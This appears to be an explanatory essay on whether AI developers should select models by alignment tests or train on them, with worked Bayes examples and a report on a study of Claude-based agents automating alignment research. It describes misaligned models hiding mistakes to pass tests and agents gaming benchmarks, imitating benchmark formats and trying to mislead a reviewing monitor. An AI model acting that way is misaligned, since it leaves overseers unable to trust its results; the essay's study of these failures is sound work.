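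The consequences can be more serious when a test is meant to detect something nobody can observe directly. AI developers want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend. A misaligned model may behave well whenever they test it. If a test can detect some misalignment, the developer has to decide whether to use it only to accept or reject finished models, or to train models to pass it.

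Alignment researchers have debated this choice with a simple example. A developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model. Its test is right 90% of the time: 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. By Bayes' rule,

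P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Since 18% of models pass, it takes about 5.6 attempts (1/0.18) on average to get one that passes. Selecting by the test raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

Suppose instead that the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If the test is easy to evade, a small change can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably make that change, because it is the shortest way to remove the penalty. Almost every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The 10% figure depends on a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions.

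### How the 50% depends on the assumptions

The benefit of retraining until a model passes depends on how good the ideas and the test are, and on whether the ideas fail independently.

| Assumptions | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of ideas work, and the test is right 90% of the time | 50% | 5.6 |
| The same, with two independent tests that a model must both pass | 90% | 11.1 |
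| 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass | 2% | depends on the pass rates |
| An even chance that no idea works, and otherwise 20% do; the test is right 90% of the time | 35% | 6.9 |

In the third row, the odds of alignment before the test are 1 to 99. Passing the test doubles them to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

The last row has the same average success rate as the first, 10%, but assumes that either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. This is more realistic, since the same people often come up with all the ideas from the same understanding of the problem. If 20% of ideas work, a passing model is aligned with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If none work, the probability is zero, but the developer will still get a pass eventually because one misaligned model in ten passes by mistake. The average of the two probabilities is 35%.

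In this version the number of failures also matters, because each one is evidence that none of the ideas work.

| Failed models before the first pass | Ideas fail independently | Perhaps no idea works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

An auditor who sees only the passing model and its test result can't tell whether the chance is 50% or 3%. She also needs to know how many models the developer discarded, which she doesn't know without a selection record.

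### The case for training on a test

The published reply to this example is that keeping a test out of training isn't always better. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test usually makes the last ratio worse, but it can also improve the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. In the example, holding the test back gives odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that the ratio falls to 1, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, up from 50%. If the share rises only to 30%, holding the test back is better. If the test is still somewhat informative after training, with a ratio of 3, a share of 25%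 is enough to match the original 50%.

Training a model on a test might improve the odds that it has the intended aims, if the training starts early. A weak model may be unable to fake the right answers, so training it to pass could shape its actual aims, and those may persist as it becomes more capable. The test could therefore be useful during training even if it would be worthless on the finished model.

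The largest training runs are so expensive that a developer may be able to afford only a few. With three attempts in the original example, there is a 55% chance that no model passes, which would leave the developer to give up or deploy a model that had failed. A developer facing that risk might reasonably care more about making the first attempt good. The reply also recommends using failures to work out which ideas are bad and stop using them, rather than drawing another idea at random.

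Some tests do harm whether developers train on them or select by them. Suppose models pass a test by admitting few mistakes. A mostly aligned model may admit its mistakes, while a misaligned one hides them. Misaligned models then pass more often than aligned ones, so choosing a model that passes lowers the chance that it is aligned.

The reply is right that no general rule follows from the example. But to compare the two strategies, a developer needs some idea of how training on the test changed the share of aligned models. The developer can estimate that share from the pass rate before training on the test, but not once every model passes. If the test is right 90% of the time, the pass rate is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of aligned models, so a pass rate of 18% implies that 10% of the models are aligned. This is a good reason to keep at least one test out of training, even if the developer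 trains on the others. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it launched its GPT-4o update.

### Automated researchers and the tests they didn't see

Most real searches fall between the two strategies. They don't train directly on the test, but they use earlier scores to choose what to try next and then take the highest scorer. Chen and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, studied agents that searched this way. Each search targeted one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or giving in to harmful requests. Five agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. For each idea, they trained a small open model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five public benchmarks for safety.

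For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had therefore closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so they could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

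Whether the final results are independent of the search depends on which test they come from.

| Test | Did the agents optimise it? | Did it help choose the method reported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden benchmark for each failure | No | Partly: it picked one of the leading methods for further testing |
| Petri audits in the main experiments | No | No |
| Petri audits in the runs on larger models | Yes | Yes |

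Petri is a tool that uses a language model to test another model in difficult situations, over one or more turns, and look for misbehaviour. In the main experiments, it was a proper test in the sense used here. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the hidden benchmark as a validation set when choosing a method. But they also report that the method ranked first using only the public benchmarks, and so chosen without the hidden one, beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They therefore judged the fixes on tests that the search had not used, and the fixes mostly worked.

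The exceptions are the runs closest to a developer's real situation. In one, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its Petri score. The winner reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because the winner was chosen by its Petri score, 65% is probably somewhat too high, and a different kind of audit would be better evidence of how close the two versions are.

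The study also gives some support to the arithmetic's assumptions. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, which is consistent with the example, where adding a second independent test helped a lot. The agents' ideas were also far from independent. For flattery, 98% of the methods were variations on one approach from an earlier paper. If that approach had a hidden flaw, dozens of further attempts would have shared it.

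A monitor found an agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes selection bias. In ten attempts the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. But the monitor was also built on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

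Similar luck affects their comparison of agents with people. The agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. But the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

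All these tests cover failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no agent cheats, because some alignment work is hard to check and its errors may be systematic. If people and agents overlook the same errors, the developer will be confident in a model that is still misaligned. A sealed test prevents the search from adapting to its questions, but it doesn't protect against an error that affects both the search and the questions.
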